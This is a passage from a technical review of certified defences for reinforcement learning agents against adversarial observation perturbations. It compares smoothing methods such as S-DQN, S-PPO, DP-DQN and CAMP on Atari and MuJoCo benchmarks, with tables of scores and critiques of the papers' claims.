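| Freeway | 0.15 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| RoadRunner | 0.01 | 45,180 | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 0.05 | 47,480 | 23,320 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 0.1 | 39,200 | 19,640 | 620 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 0.15 | 16,860 | 16,540 | 4,680 | 20 |

In Pong and Freeway, σ = 0.1 is the obvious choice because it gives almost as much clean reward as 0.05 and protects against much larger attacks. Raising σ to 0.15 lowers every Pong score, including those under attack.

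In Freeway, σ = 0.15 is a worse trade than the raw scores suggest. The agent scores 26.4 in clean play and 20.2 at the largest attack budget, against 33.6 and 0 for σ = 0.05. But an agent can score about 20 while ignoring its observations. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) found that a WocaR agent under strong attack always moved forward, whatever the state, and earned around 21. This also supports the earlier inference that the agents stuck on 22.2 repeat a single action. Measured from that baseline, the agent at σ = 0.15 has less than half the clean-play skill of the agent at σ = 0.05, and none under the strongest attack.

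To choose a noise level for a new task, a practitioner can start from the largest attack budget the agent has to withstand. In Pong and Freeway, a noise level at least three times the ℓ∞ budget kept the loss under attack to about six points. The practitioner can then train denoisers at a few levels around three times the budget, which takes about 12 hours each, and keep the highest level whose clean reward is acceptable. Comparing the agent's score with that of the best constant action helps avoid mistaking a passive agent for a robust one.

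This procedure fails on RoadRunner. At an attack budget of 0.03, the smoothed agent keeps less than a tenth of the plain DQN's clean score at all four noise levels. At the highest level, it loses almost two thirds of that score even without an attack. Changing the base agent helps far more on this game than changing σ. Scores also vary widely between episodes, with a spread of 8,807 at σ = 0.05, so five episodes are too few to tell whether the clean scores at σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05 differ.

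### Choosing the number of noisy copies

A vote over a handful of copies is enough for clean play. Sun and colleagues measured the plain version in Pong at σ = 0.1:

| Noisy copies per step | Clean score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 ± 3.2 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 0.0092 |
| 10 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 0.0106 |
| 100 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1154 |

Going from one copy to five recovers most of the missing points. Ten copies take only 15% longer than five, presumably because the hardware processes them together, but a hundred take eleven times as long as ten. A game of 2,500 steps lasts about 27 seconds with ten copies and nearly five minutes with a hundred. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose an action every four frames, which leaves 0.067 seconds for each decision. Ten copies would fit into that time on this hardware, but a hundred would be too slow.

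Certification takes far more noisy copies than play does. With five votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 55 percentage points, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. For the same vote, the exact binomial method certifies a radius of 0.012 at σ = 0.1.

The clean Pong score in the main results, 20.4 ± 0.5, is the same as the score with five copies, so the attacked DQN agents probably used five copies. If so, the attacked scores, the certified radii (100 copies) and the reward lower bounds (one copy) come from three slightly different agents. Sun and colleagues do not report how the number of copies affects the score under attack.

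### Diffusion models as denoisers

Image researchers have since replaced DnCNN with diffusion models, networks that learn to reverse a gradual addition of noise. After i steps, the noisy image is √ᾱ times the clean one plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ shrinks as i grows. A defender can find the step at which (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ = σ², multiply the noisy input by √ᾱ to match it, and start denoising there. One diffusion model can therefore handle many noise levels, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) warns that denoising over many steps is slow and accumulates errors until the result differs substantially from the clean image.

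The reinforcement learning method closest to S-DQN is DP-DQN, which Sun and Zheng published in March 2024, a few months before the S-DQN paper appeared at ICML. They train a diffusion model on frames from clean play. During play, the agent adds a little noise to each frame and runs several denoising steps to produce a set of plausible clean frames. It then finds each action's lowest Q-value across that set and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Unlike S-DQN, DP-DQN also continues to train the Q-network, using the same worst-case rule in its training targets.

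Sun and Zheng tested one version with a standard diffusion model and a faster version that compresses many denoising steps into a few. For these versions, the table shows the lowest score under any of their three attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255 (about 0.059). For S-DQN, it shows the lower of the two attacked scores at a budget of 0.05.

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked |
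|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-DQN, standard diffusion | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.6 |
| DP-DQN, fast diffusion | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 |
| S-DQN on plain DQN | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 | 14.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

The two papers use different attacks, so small differences in score mean little. DP-DQN's scores are steadier, while S-DQN's clean scores are generally higher. Sun and Zheng trained their agent against perturbations of 1/255 and used the same policy at every attack budget, which suggests that the diffusion model can be used without knowing the size of the attack in advance.

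Most of the protection in Pong comes from the denoising. A plain DQN behind the diffusion model scored 18.8 under the learned attacker at 15/255, against 19.3 for the complete method, while the cautious rule without the diffusion model scored −21. Sun and Zheng also found that extra denoising steps did not lower the score, although image classification researchers had warned against them. Atari frames vary much less than photographs, so errors may be less likely to build up.

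DP-DQN has no smoothing certificate, and its paper reports that the diffusion model makes it slow to run. An agent could replace S-DQN's DnCNN with a diffusion model and still certify its actions, provided it added the full smoothing noise to each copy of the observation. Running the diffusion model a hundred times per step would multiply the running time.

CaDiff, from *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025), extends diffusion denoising to agents that receive noisy, incomplete observations and noisy rewards. It varies the number of denoising steps with the strength of the noise. In its ablations, denoising the observations helped much more than denoising the rewards, which the paper attributes to observations having more dimensions.

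All of these denoisers rely on the attack looking like noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion defences withstand attacks with a small norm because those attacks barely change what a picture shows. The team, which includes both developers of DP-DQN, built an attack called SHIFT that uses a diffusion model to generate a false but realistic frame that fits the agent's recent observations. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crossing. They report that SHIFT defeated every defence they tested, including the diffusion-based ones, and cut the agents' rewards by more than half.

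S-DQN's certificate does not protect against such an attack either. If a car in Freeway covers 40 pixels that differ from the road by half the brightness range, erasing the car is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 3.2, almost 30 times the largest radius that Sun and colleagues certified in that game.

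## Training a smoothed agent for continuous control

S-PPO is Sun and colleagues' agent for continuous control. Its policy network learns to act on noisy observations without a denoiser, and the smoothing is part of the policy that PPO trains.

### The training loop

Like ordinary PPO, S-PPO alternates between playing and updating its networks:

1. At each step, draw several noisy copies of the state at noise level σ. For each copy, the policy network returns a mean and a spread for every component of the action.
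2. For each component, take the median of the means and the median of the spreads. These two medians define a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent samples its action.
3. After a batch of episodes, train a value network to predict, from the clean state, the discounted reward still to come.
4. For each stored state, draw fresh noise, compute the medians again, and update the policy network with PPO's clipped loss.

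The loss uses the probabilities that the smoothed policy π̃ gives to the actions taken. Let R be the ratio π̃(a|s; θ)/π̃(a|s; θ_old), where θ_old stands for the weights before the update. Let Â be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. The loss is then

L = −E[ min( R Â, clip(R, 1 − c, 1 + c) Â ) ],

where c limits how far an update can usefully move the policy. After training, the agent stops sampling its actions and uses the median of the means.

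### What the median changes

A simpler method would add noise to each state once and train ordinary PPO on the result. The network would then have to respond well to every noisy copy, whereas S-PPO only needs the median response to be good. Suppose five noisy copies of a state produce torques of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.2 and would stay there if the last torque fell to 0.5, so the S-PPO update does not correct that torque. The simpler method would draw a copy like the last one about one time in five and update the network to correct its response.

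The median also varies less than a single output, so the reward that follows an action depends less on the noise the agent drew. For normally distributed outputs, the median of five has about 54% of the standard deviation of a single output.

Sun and colleagues chose the median because outliers hardly affect it, and they argue that it estimates the expected action better than the mean with few samples. That holds only if outliers are common. For normally distributed outputs, the mean of five samples varies less than their median, with a standard deviation 45% of that of a single output. A better reason to use the median is that it bounds the action even when the range of the outputs is unknown.

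The S-PPO experiments do not include a comparison with PPO trained on single noisy copies, so the benefit of using the median during training is unknown. Results in Walker suggest that it may be small. The trained agent scored 4,654 ± 168 with one noisy copy per step at test time and 4,552 ± 65 with a hundred. If the network relied on the median to filter out bad outputs, it should have done worse with one copy.

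Using fewer copies also saves time. The agent took 0.0094 seconds per step with a hundred copies and 0.0026 with ten. Walker's simulator advances 0.008 seconds per action, so only the hundred-copy agent would be too slow to run in real time on that hardware.

S-PPO has no denoiser because PPO tolerates noise. A denoiser would probably help less in continuous control than in Atari anyway. It can infer much of a noisy pixel from the pixels around it, but Walker's 17 readings share much less information with each other.

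### Combining S-PPO with robust training

Three versions of S-PPO combine the smoothed policy with SGLD, RADIAL or WocaR. Two others, S-ATLA and S-PA-ATLA, train against a learned adversary that also takes medians over noisy copies of the state. S-ATLA's adversary changes the observation directly, while S-PA-ATLA keeps PA-ATLA's fixed gradient step but includes the smoothing noise when computing it.

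The adversary's published loss appears to contain an error. It drops the minus sign from the agent's loss, because the adversary is trained to lower the reward, but it still takes the minimum of the two terms. It should take the maximum, because otherwise the clip no longer limits how far the adversary's policy moves in one update. This could be a misprint that is absent from the code.

### Scores in Walker and Hopper

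Sun and colleagues trained S-PPO for 2 million steps. They trained each method 15 times and chose a median agent by its clean reward and its scores under two attacks, MAD and Min-RS. They tested only that agent against the two learned attackers, Optimal and PA-AD, which required too much computation to run on all 15. Each score is an average over 50 episodes, with σ = 0.2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075. The attacked columns below give each agent's lowest score under the four attacks. In the last two rows, the S-PPO agents are S-ATLA and S-PA-ATLA.

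| Walker | S-PPO, clean | S-PPO, attacked | Unsmoothed, attacked | +RS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4,552 | 944 | 275 | 401 |
| SGLD | 4,566 | 4,026 | 718 | 717 |
| WocaR | 4,363 | 3,867 | 1,950 | 1,362 |
| RADIAL | 2,117 | 689 | 132 | 145 |
| ATLA | 4,897 | 2,170 | 263 | 322 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,407 | 144 | 183 | 322 |

| Hopper | S-PPO, clean | S-PPO, attacked | Unsmoothed, attacked | +RS, attacked |
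|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,583 | 995 | 695 | 707 |
| SGLD | 2,894 | 1,523 | 1,087 | 1,059 |
| WocaR | 2,335 | 1,053 | 1,111 | 1,084 |
| RADIAL | 3,756 | 1,212 | 900 | 1,011 |
| ATLA | 3,770 | 1,752 | 1,124 | 1,129 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,737 | 1,655 | 1,110 | 1,365 |

S-PPO has a higher clean reward than the unsmoothed version of the same method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions are RADIAL in Walker, where the reward falls by 104 points, and WocaR in Hopper, where it falls by 36%, from 3,652 to 2,335.

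The best result under attack comes from combining smoothed training with the SGLD penalty. Under the PA-AD attack in Walker, the score of S-PPO with SGLD falls from 4,566 to 4,026, while that of plain S-PPO falls from 4,552 to 1,077. SGLD-PPO scores 718 under the same attack without smoothing and 717 with noise added only at test time. The learned-attack scores all come from one agent per method, so their variation between training runs is unknown, but these differences are large.

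Training against a learned adversary gives less consistent results. S-ATLA has the highest clean reward in both tasks and the best attacked score in Hopper. In Walker, S-PA-ATLA falls to 144 under the Optimal attack and to 372 under PA-AD, even though it trained against the same kind of adversary as PA-AD. One possible explanation is that the adversary trained badly, perhaps because of the faulty clip.

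Many of the attacked Hopper agents are probably standing still. The simulator awards one point for each step the body stays upright, so a Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000. Ten of the 18 attacked scores in the Hopper table lie between 995 and 1,129. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for its adversarially trained Hopper, 1,001 ± 30 and 1,032 ± 47 under the two most damaging attacks. Such small spreads would be surprising if the body were hopping and falling at different times. If standing still scores 1,000, S-PPO with SGLD keeps only about 28% of the reward it gets from moving when it is under attack.

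### How the attack compares with the noise

The noise is much stronger relative to the attack here than in Atari. An attack that changes all 17 of Walker's readings by 0.075 has an ℓ2 size of 0.31, or about 1.5σ. The largest Atari attack has an ℓ2 size of 4.2, or 42σ at σ = 0.1. The action bound can therefore cover the attacks tried in Walker. Calculated from the published Action Divergence, the average diagonal of the range of possible actions under such an attack is about 0.9 for S-PPO with SGLD and 1.8 for plain S-PPO, out of a possible 4.9.

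The guarantee does not extend to the episode's reward. Over 1,000 steps, the same per-step attack amounts to an episode budget of about 49σ, far more than a reward lower bound can cover.

A tight action bound also doesn't reliably mean a high attacked score. In Walker, S-PPO with SGLD and S-PPO with WocaR have the tightest bounds and lose the least reward. In Hopper, WocaR has the second-tightest bound but nearly the lowest attacked score, while S-ATLA has the loosest bound and the highest attacked score. The bound limits how far the action can move, but a small change may still topple Hopper's one-legged body when it is close to falling.

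### Choosing the noise level

Sun and colleagues trained plain S-PPO at three noise levels:

| Task | σ | Clean | MAD | Min-RS | Optimal | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.1 | 4,798 | 4,316 | 1,598 | 2,853 | 822 |
| Walker | 0.2 | 4,552 | 4,386 | 3,203 | 944 | 1,077 |
| Walker | 0.3 | 4,207 | 4,218 | 2,098 | 744 | 915 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3,392 | 2,653 | 1,014 | 569 | 918 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 3,583 | 2,765 | 1,049 | 995 | 1,190 |
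| Hopper | 0.3 | 3,642 | 2,864 | 1,135 | 1,366 | 2,083 |

They judge a noise level of 0.2 best for Walker and 0.3 best for Hopper, but use 0.2 everywhere for simplicity. The Hopper result is clear because every score, including the clean one, rises with the noise level. The best value may be higher still, since 0.3 was the highest level tested. Because the main results use 0.2, they probably understate how well S-PPO can perform in Hopper.

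The choice of noise level is less certain in Walker. More noise steadily lowers clean reward, but the attacked scores follow no consistent pattern. The agent with σ = 0.2 has the highest minimum score, at 944, compared with 822 and 744 for the other two. Under the Optimal attack, however, the agent with σ = 0.1 scores three times as much as the one with σ = 0.2. Differences between individual agents could explain much of this variation, so a practitioner should test several trained agents at each noise level with the learned attackers before choosing.

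### Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Sun and colleagues tested only plain S-PPO on three other simulated bodies. The attacked scores are again the lowest of four.

| Body | ℓ∞ budget | Plain PPO, clean | S-PPO, clean | Plain PPO, attacked | S-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 6,141 | 5,654 | −1,817 | 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,371 | 5,140 | −489 | 2,648 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 4,913 | 6,956 | 153 | 265 |

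S-PPO lowers the clean reward by 8% in Ant and 4% in HalfCheetah, while adding noise to plain PPO at test time lowers it by less than 2% in both. But under attack, S-PPO does far better than plain PPO, with or without the added noise.

In Humanoid, S-PPO raises the clean reward by 42% and appears almost immune to the attacks tested other than PA-AD. It scores 6,785 under the Optimal attack but 265 under PA-AD. The Optimal attacker has to learn to change several hundred readings at once, which is hard, while PA-AD's learned part only chooses a direction for 17 torques. The high score under the Optimal attack therefore probably reflects a weak attacker.

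Humanoid may also be harder to protect because its observation has 376 readings. Changing each by 0.075 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 7σ, compared with 3σ for the HalfCheetah attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain S-PPO still loses 79% of its reward on Walker, where the attack's norm is only 1.5σ.

Li and colleagues trained agents adversarially without smoothing, which allows a rough comparison with S-PPO. At the same budget of 0.15, their HalfCheetah agent scored 1,412 without an attack and 1,079 under the worst attack, both far below S-PPO. Their Ant agent scored 1,709 and 1,648, so it lost most of its clean reward but scored well above S-PPO under attack. Each team trained its own agents and attackers, so only large differences are informative.

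Li and colleagues attribute the lost reward to the strength of the adversary during training. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many robust but low-scoring policies that gradient training cannot escape, and they recommend using a weaker one. Smoothing may similarly weaken the adversary, because the median reduces the effect of each perturbation, though nobody has tested this. Such a weakening would help explain why S-ATLA earns a clean reward of 4,897 in Walker, compared with 3,564 for ATLA without smoothing.

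Independent tests of S-PPO are hard to find. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) evaluates PPO, SGLD-PPO, ATLA and WocaR on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, but no smoothed agent. It replaces the single attack budget with a separate one for each reading. An error of 0.2 may be harmless in one reading and serious in another, so using the same σ for every reading has the same weakness as using a single budget.

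### Robots and teams of agents

Kumar and colleagues named control in the physical world and multi-agent tasks as the next steps for smoothing. In some later papers' titles, "smoothing" means something different. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), for example, penalises a policy for giving different actions in similar states. This makes a robot's movements steadier but provides no certificate of robustness.

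*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids continuous actions for robots. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. The method adds noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged, and uses another model to sort each answer into one of a few classes. For a service robot, the classes could be commands such as "base-forward" or "gripper-open", so the certified radius for a smoothed classifier applies to the command. As with a DQN, the certificate covers only one decision at a time.

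*CertVLA* (2026) keeps the actions continuous. It defends vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, against physical visual attacks. Its certificate combines an action-consistency check with calibration over whole episodes. The threat differs from the one S-PPO addresses, because an object placed in the scene can completely change a patch of the image, and a small ℓ2 radius does not cover such a change.

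With several agents, a certificate has to hold for all of them. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes a radius for each agent and takes the smallest as the team's radius, so adding an agent can shrink this radius but never increase it. The sampling errors also add up, so 95% joint confidence for four agents requires about 98.75% confidence for each.

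*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on a team. Four robots share one PPO policy on an 8-by-8 grid. Each sees a 5-by-5 window and either waits or moves one cell, so the actions are discrete. The score is the share of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps. Adv-PPO trains on perturbed observations. MACER, a method from image classification, adds a penalty when the certified radius falls below a target.

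| Training | Clean success | Worst attacked success | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER during play | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER on recorded play | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last agent learned from episodes that the Adv-PPO agent had played. It has the largest radius but the worst performance. Ahmed attributes the poor performance to the agent reaching states that those episodes didn't contain. This supports collecting data with the smoothed policy being trained, as S-PPO does.

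It is less clear that the radius penalty caused the improvement from 59.2% to 77.5%. The mean radius hardly changed, and the extra training also used more perturbed observations and encouraged more exploration. As printed, the penalty depends on vote counts, which have no useful gradient, so the code must use something smoother if the penalty has any effect. Running the same extra training without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused the improvement.

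Ahmed uses the trained policies without smoothing, because voting over noisy copies at σ = 0.1 cut clean success to about 65% for all of them. The certified radii therefore apply only to the smoothed agents, which Ahmed considers impractical to use. The large drop is surprising, since the best policy averaged 94.8% over 21 kinds of interference, four of which were Gaussian noise of different strengths. The voting procedure may be partly responsible. If it abstains when the vote is close, as Cohen and colleagues' classifier can, and the robot then waits, some robots would run out of time.

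## Training on the certificate itself

S-DQN and S-PPO learn to play well in noise, and their certificates are computed afterwards. At USENIX Security in August 2025, Wang and colleagues presented CAMP, which puts a quantity derived from the certificate into the training loss of a DQN. They accept that training on noisy observations protects the score at test time, but object that it doesn't directly enlarge the certified radius. They argue that, as a result, the guaranteed mean reward falls quickly to zero as the attack budget grows, and is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

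A training algorithm cannot differentiate the certificate. To find the largest episode budget B at which the mean reward provably stays above a target ξ, a defender samples thousands of episodes, computes the bound of Kumar and colleagues, and searches for B by trial and error. CAMP derives a loss to replace this search in three steps, each of which discards some information.

### A radius from the worst episode

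The bound on the mean reward adds up one term for each sampled score. Wang and colleagues keep only the term for the lowest score, r₁, and solve for B:

B = σ [ Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁) ].

Here P₁ is a lower confidence limit on the probability of scoring at least r₁. Every sampled episode scored at least that much, so P₁ is the same for all agents. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, it is 0.986. The radius therefore depends on the agent only through its single worst episode. For a target of 100 in Cartpole, where the maximum is 200, the formula gives these values:

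| Lowest of 10,000 scores | ξ/r₁ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.21σ |
| 150 | 0.67 | 1.78σ |
| 110 | 0.91 | 0.87σ |
| 101 | 0.99 | none |
| 20 | above 1 | none |

Suppose 9,999 episodes reach 200 and one ends at 20. The formula then gives no radius for a target of 100, although the full bound still guarantees a mean of 100 up to about B = 2.2σ. In one-point Pong, a single loss among the 10,000 games makes r₁ zero, so the formula can't certify any positive target. This would happen to practically any real Pong agent, since even the CAMP agent trained without noise won only 91% of its games.

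This weakness doesn't affect the published certificates, which use the full bound. The formula is meant to show that the radius can be written as a function of a target.

### From the mean score to the gap between Q-values

The second step replaces the worst episode with the mean score in noise, J̄. If the total reward lies between Jmin and Jmax, the mean under attack stays above ξ for every budget up to

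B = σ [ Φ⁻¹((J̄ − Jmin)/(Jmax − Jmin)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − Jmin)/(Jmax − Jmin)) ].

Wang and colleagues call this the soft radius. It fixes the problem in the Cartpole example, where the radius would be about 3.7σ if the mean were known exactly. Their proof treats the perturbations as a fixed vector, but the result also holds against an adaptive adversary. This follows from the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which bounds the probability at each reward threshold by a convex function. Because the function is convex, applying the bound at every threshold guarantees at least as much as applying it once to the mean.

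The soft radius does not account for how the scores are distributed. In Cartpole, the soft radius for a target of 100 is 0.67σ both for an agent that always scores 150 and for one that scores 200 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. From 10,000 episodes, the full bound would certify the first agent up to 1.78σ and the second only up to 0.63σ.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with the target fixed, the agent can enlarge its soft radius only by raising its mean score under noise. Ordinary training on noisy observations already aims to do this, so the derivation has not yet produced anything that the criticised method lacks.

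The new element comes from the third step, which divides the episode into single decisions. This step applies CROP's radius for mean smoothing to the optimal Q-values, averaged over the noise. If the perturbation at every step stays within that radius, the best action a₁ always keeps a higher averaged Q-value than the runner-up a₂, and the perturbations do not lower the optimal return.

The third step is the biggest compromise. For training, CAMP returns to the single-step guarantees that Kumar and colleagues set out to avoid. It also replaces the unknown optimal Q-values with the network's. The radius applies to an agent that averages over many noisy copies of each observation, whereas the certified agent acts on one noisy copy.

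### The radius loss

A larger gap between the top two Q-values generally means a larger radius, so CAMP trains on the gap:

L = λ max( 0, η − [ Q(s + δ, a₁) − Q(s + δ, a₂) ] ).

The loss falls as the gap widens and reaches zero when the gap equals η. Wang and colleagues set η to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch, so the loss stays above zero in almost every state. The weight λ scales the loss. A second network, described below, switches the loss off in states where it does not also rank a₁ above a₂.

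The gap is an imperfect substitute for the radius. A gap of 20% of the range gives a radius of 0.25σ if it runs from 40% to 60%, but 0.76σ if it runs from 79% to 99%.

A more serious difference is that the loss is computed on one noisy copy at a time. Suppose one copy of a frame gives "up" a Q-value of 2 and "down" 0, and another copy gives the reverse. Each copy has a gap of 2, but the actions' average Q-values are equal, so the radius is zero. The loss therefore encourages a large gap on each copy without directly encouraging the network to choose the same action on all of them, so any agreement between copies has to come from the rest of the training.

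### Policy imitation

A DQN can't simply add the radius loss to its usual loss, because widening the gap can raise the highest Q-value, as Wang and colleagues explained in their conference talk. Ordinary training computes the target for the current state from the highest Q-value of the next state, so any inflation feeds back into the targets. If the radius loss holds the top Q-value 0.1 above its target in every state, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the total inflation grows to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with true values in Cartpole that never exceed 100. Inflation that differs between actions can also change which one looks best, and the agent then learns a worse policy.

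CAMP avoids this by using two networks. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way, without the radius loss. The main network has no Q-value targets. It is trained to copy the reference network's preferences and to minimize the radius loss, so its inflated values can't enter any target.

To compare preferences, the method passes each network's Q-values through a softmax, which converts them into shares that add up to one, and trains the main network to match the reference network's shares. Adding the same constant to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged, so to match them exactly, the main network has to reproduce only the differences between the reference network's Q-values. The imitation loss therefore opposes the radius loss whenever the main network's gap is wider than the reference network's.

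In Cartpole and Highway, the two networks learn together, taking turns to act in the environment and storing their experience separately. For Atari, Wang and colleagues found it more stable to train the reference network for 10 million steps first. They then froze it and trained a copy with the CAMP loss for another million steps. In Pong and Freeway, the copy's score dropped when the CAMP loss was introduced, then settled before 200,000 steps.

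### The experiments

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with two baselines. The Gaussian baseline, which follows Kumar and colleagues, is a DQN trained on noisy observations. NoisyNet instead adds noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration. Wang and colleagues cited S-DQN as a way to improve the reward of provably robust agents, but did not compare CAMP with it.

Each agent's certificate is the lower bound on its mean reward, computed from 10,000 episodes. The results are plotted as curves, and the text lists the budgets where CAMP's advantage is clearest but not the returns at those budgets. In the table, Atari noise levels and budgets are on the 0–1 pixel scale, and every budget covers the whole episode.

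| Environment | Actions | σ | Budgets with the clearest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, latest frame only | 2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Cartpole, five latest frames | 2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0, at σ = 0.4 |
| Highway | 4 | 0.4 to 2.0 | none singled out; large gains at every σ |
| Pong, one point | 6 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway, hard mode | 3 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
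| Bank Heist | 18 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0 to 0.30 |

Highway is a driving simulator in which the agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Bank Heist is an Atari maze game. All the Atari games end after 250 frames.

NoisyNet did worse than the Gaussian baseline and obtained no certificate in single-frame Cartpole at σ = 0.2, so the Atari comparison leaves it out.

Some of the Atari gains must be very small. In Freeway, both CAMP and the Gaussian baseline scored 4.00 when trained without noise, which is probably close to the most an agent can score in 250 frames. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, even an agent that always scored 4 would have a guaranteed mean of about 3.0 at a budget of 0.15 and about 0.15 at a budget of 0.40. So at the upper end of the table's range, CAMP and the baseline can differ by at most a small fraction of one crossing.

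### Where the certified return doubles

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that CAMP achieves "up to twice the certified expected return" of the baselines. The doubling occurs in five-frame Cartpole at σ = 0.4, for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. They describe this as their most significant improvement and report subtler gains in Atari.

The claim also implies an upper limit on the baseline's return. CAMP can't have a guaranteed return above 200, so at a budget of 0.2, only half of σ, the Gaussian agent's guaranteed return was at most 100. The bound then implies that the Gaussian agent averaged no more than about 140 in noise with no attacker present. The same method scored 199.50 when trained without noise.

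Much of the doubling therefore comes from better ordinary performance under noise. The training curves support this, since CAMP reached higher scores earlier than the Gaussian baseline when the noise was strong. Noise at σ = 0.4 is severe in Cartpole, where a standard episode ends once the pole tilts 12 degrees (0.21 radians).

At larger budgets, a small improvement in the success rate in unattacked episodes is enough to double the guaranteed rate. When B is 2.5σ, raising the unattacked success rate from 95% to 99% raises the guaranteed rate from 20% to 43%. For σ = 0.4, this budget is 1.0, the top of the range in which CAMP doubles the return.

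An unlucky training run for the baseline could produce the same result. The doubling appears at one of five noise levels, and the paper doesn't mention training several agents at each level. According to its reproduction instructions, DQN training "can be highly unstable" and agents may differ between graphics cards. The accompanying scripts reproduce single-frame Cartpole at σ = 0.2, so they don't test the doubling.

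Wang and colleagues also report that their Gaussian baseline gave different results from those in the Policy Smoothing paper. They suggest this is because they used a different software library and scaled pixels to [0, 1]. Repeating the σ = 0.4 comparison with several agents per method and reporting each agent's mean score in noise would distinguish a better certificate from better play.

### What the ablations can't separate

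CAMP differs from the Gaussian baseline in two ways, the radius loss and the imitation. Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 16 in Cartpole but did not test zero, which would have removed the radius loss and kept the imitation. Imitation might help by itself, because the main network learns from a trained network's preferences instead of noisy Q-value targets. In Atari, the main network also starts from a fully trained agent and gets a million more steps than the baseline.

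The certified return stayed roughly constant across these values of λ, but fell in a few cases that combined a small λ with strong noise or a large λ with weak noise. For a task with two actions, the loss functions suggest why. Let p be the share that the reference network gives to its preferred action, so p is at least 0.5. If the main network prefers the same action, slightly widening its gap between the two actions raises the imitation loss by at most 1 − p times the increase in the gap and lowers the radius loss by λ times that increase. If η is treated as a constant in the update, the radius loss therefore outweighs the imitation loss for every λ of 0.5 or more until the gap reaches η. Testing values of λ between 0 and 0.5 would therefore be more informative than testing the range from 1 to 16.

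Wang and colleagues offer the smallest Q-value gap as direct evidence that the radius loss works. That gap was zero for every ordinary agent and usually positive for CAMP agents. The CAMP agent with the largest value, 0.0002, had a noise level of 0.8. Even if its Q-values spanned a range of only 1, that gap near the middle of the range would give a radius of about 0.0002.

Rounding may explain much of the difference. Neural networks normally compute in single precision, where the smallest step between numbers from 64 to 128 is about 0.0000076. An ordinary DQN's Q-values in Cartpole fall in that range when the pole will stay up for another 100 steps or so, and any smaller gap between them would be recorded as zero. Of CAMP's 48 recorded values, 36 are below this step, and three of those are exactly zero. CAMP's Q-values don't have to match real returns, so they can be much smaller, with finer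 steps between them.

The minimum gap is also a poor measure of whether CAMP enlarges typical radii. A network's output changes continuously, so the gap has to pass through zero wherever the preferred action switches from left to right. The smallest recorded gap mostly shows how close the agent happened to come to such a point. The median gap as a share of the Q-value range would be a better measure.

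CAMP roughly doubles the training time in most environments. On an H100 graphics card, training on Pong took 27.9 hours with CAMP and 12.7 with the baseline, but CAMP added only half an hour on Bank Heist. Part of the Pong increase probably comes from testing the main network every 1,000 steps, compared with every 100,000 for the reference network.

### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues also attacked the agents with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an observation through a series of small gradient steps, and with AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Both attacks had a fixed ℓ2 budget for the episode and were designed to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

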